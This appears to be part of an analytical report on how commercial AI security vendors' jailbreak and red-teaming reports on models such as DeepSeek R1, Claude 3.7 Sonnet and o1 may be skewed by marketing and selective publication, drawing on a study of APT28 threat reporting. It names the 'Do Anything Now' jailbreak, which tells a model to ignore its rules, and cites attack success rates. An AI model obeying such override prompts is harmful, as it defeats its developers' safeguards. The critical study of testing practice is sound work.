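Commercial reports can all be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea of whom a hacking group attacks. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society. Yet in one of the group's campaigns, 21% of the targets were from civil society, compared with 24% from governments.

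Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias, towards civil society, and that counting reports can't prove that profit caused the pattern. Deibert, a co-author, heads Citizen Lab, one of the independent centres whose work the study compares favourably with the industry's.

A similar bias could affect reports on AI models. Suppose many firms test a new model with different attacks, and their success rates are spread evenly between 20% and 90%, with an average of 55%. If only the firms with rates above 60% publish, the average published rate is 75%, even though every published result is correct. Vendors don't list the tests they decided not to write up, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

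Marketing may also influence which subjects vendors neglect. A report on a model that few businesses use does little to advertise the vendor, however unsafe the model is. SPLX's GPT-5 test included a whole category for issues such as whether a chatbot would recommend a competitor, which is important to corporate customers but of little interest to anyone else.

### Vendors that praised a new model

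Vendors have also published several favourable reports on new models. Holistic AI tried 37 jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported that the model resisted all of them. OpenAI's o1 had also resisted all 37, while R1 had resisted 12 and Grok-3 one. Two weeks later, Holistic AI gave GPT-4.5 a score of 36 out of 37.

These reports are good evidence against the strongest version of the bias claim, but they also show that praise can be marketing. After Claude got a perfect score, Holistic AI called its resistance "flawless" and told businesses they could use the model "with confidence", then recommended continuous security audits and invited readers to book a demo. Other vendors gave much the same advice about models that had failed badly, so the advice can't have depended much on the result.

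Claude's perfect score on 37 prompts still leaves a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 100% for its resistance, and that range applies only to prompts of the same kind. The set included well-known prompts such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to ignore its rules. Developers had had plenty of time to train against these. Lakera, another AI security firm, was more restrained in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025). In May, Lakera ranked the model second overall and gave it a risk score of 31.54, with 56.7 in its worst category and zero in its best.

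News coverage of the favourable report also had problems. Holistic AI gave its findings to Fortune as an exclusive, and Lazzaro called the audit "independent". The firm may have had no ties to Anthropic, but it tested the model with a platform it sold.

Lazzaro also reported that, on 200 additional prompts about sensitive topics, o1 gave unsafe answers 2% of the time and R1 11%. In Holistic AI's own table, these rates are out of 237 prompts, which include the 37 jailbreaks. R1 gave 27 unsafe answers across all 237 and failed 25 of the jailbreaks. If each failed jailbreak counted as an unsafe answer, R1 gave two unsafe answers on the other 200 prompts, or 1%, while o1 gave five, or 2.5%. On that count, R1 did no worse than o1 on the 200 prompts Lazzaro described, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

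A vendor that updates a leaderboard regularly has less freedom to choose which results to announce, because it has to publish even when it has no embarrassing result to report. F5, which sells network and application security, updates one that ranks models on its own security index. In the August 2026 edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), four Anthropic models scored between 94.68 and 98.01. F5 still chooses the models and designs the index.

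### The case for the vendors

A vendor's motive is a reason to check its findings, not evidence that they are wrong. In later tests, CAISI and most other testers also found R1 easier to attack than OpenAI's reasoning models.

The vendors also published much of the evidence that critics have used against them. Cisco's chart shows how badly Llama did. SPLX published the scores that undercut its claim about prompt hardening, and Enkrypt put its full report online, where anyone could compare it with the press release. Companies interested only in promotion could have left all this out. Maschmeyer and colleagues similarly describe reports on hacking as both marketing and a public good, because people who aren't customers can use the information too.

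Early security information was also useful because people and businesses were adopting DeepSeek's models quickly. According to TechRadar, about 12 million people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within two days. A reader commenting under Cisco's post noted that Nvidia and Amazon were already offering R1 to their customers, and asked why they had not warned of risks on the scale Cisco described. Lazzaro wrote that companies and governments deciding whether to use or ban particular models wanted a clear picture of their security.

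A company choosing a model in early February had little to go on except the vendors' reports. The academic study by Zhou and colleagues came out in late February, and CAISI didn't publish until September.

FAR.AI was the main exception. It published a much milder verdict on R1 only three days after Cisco's report, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the vendors' stronger language.
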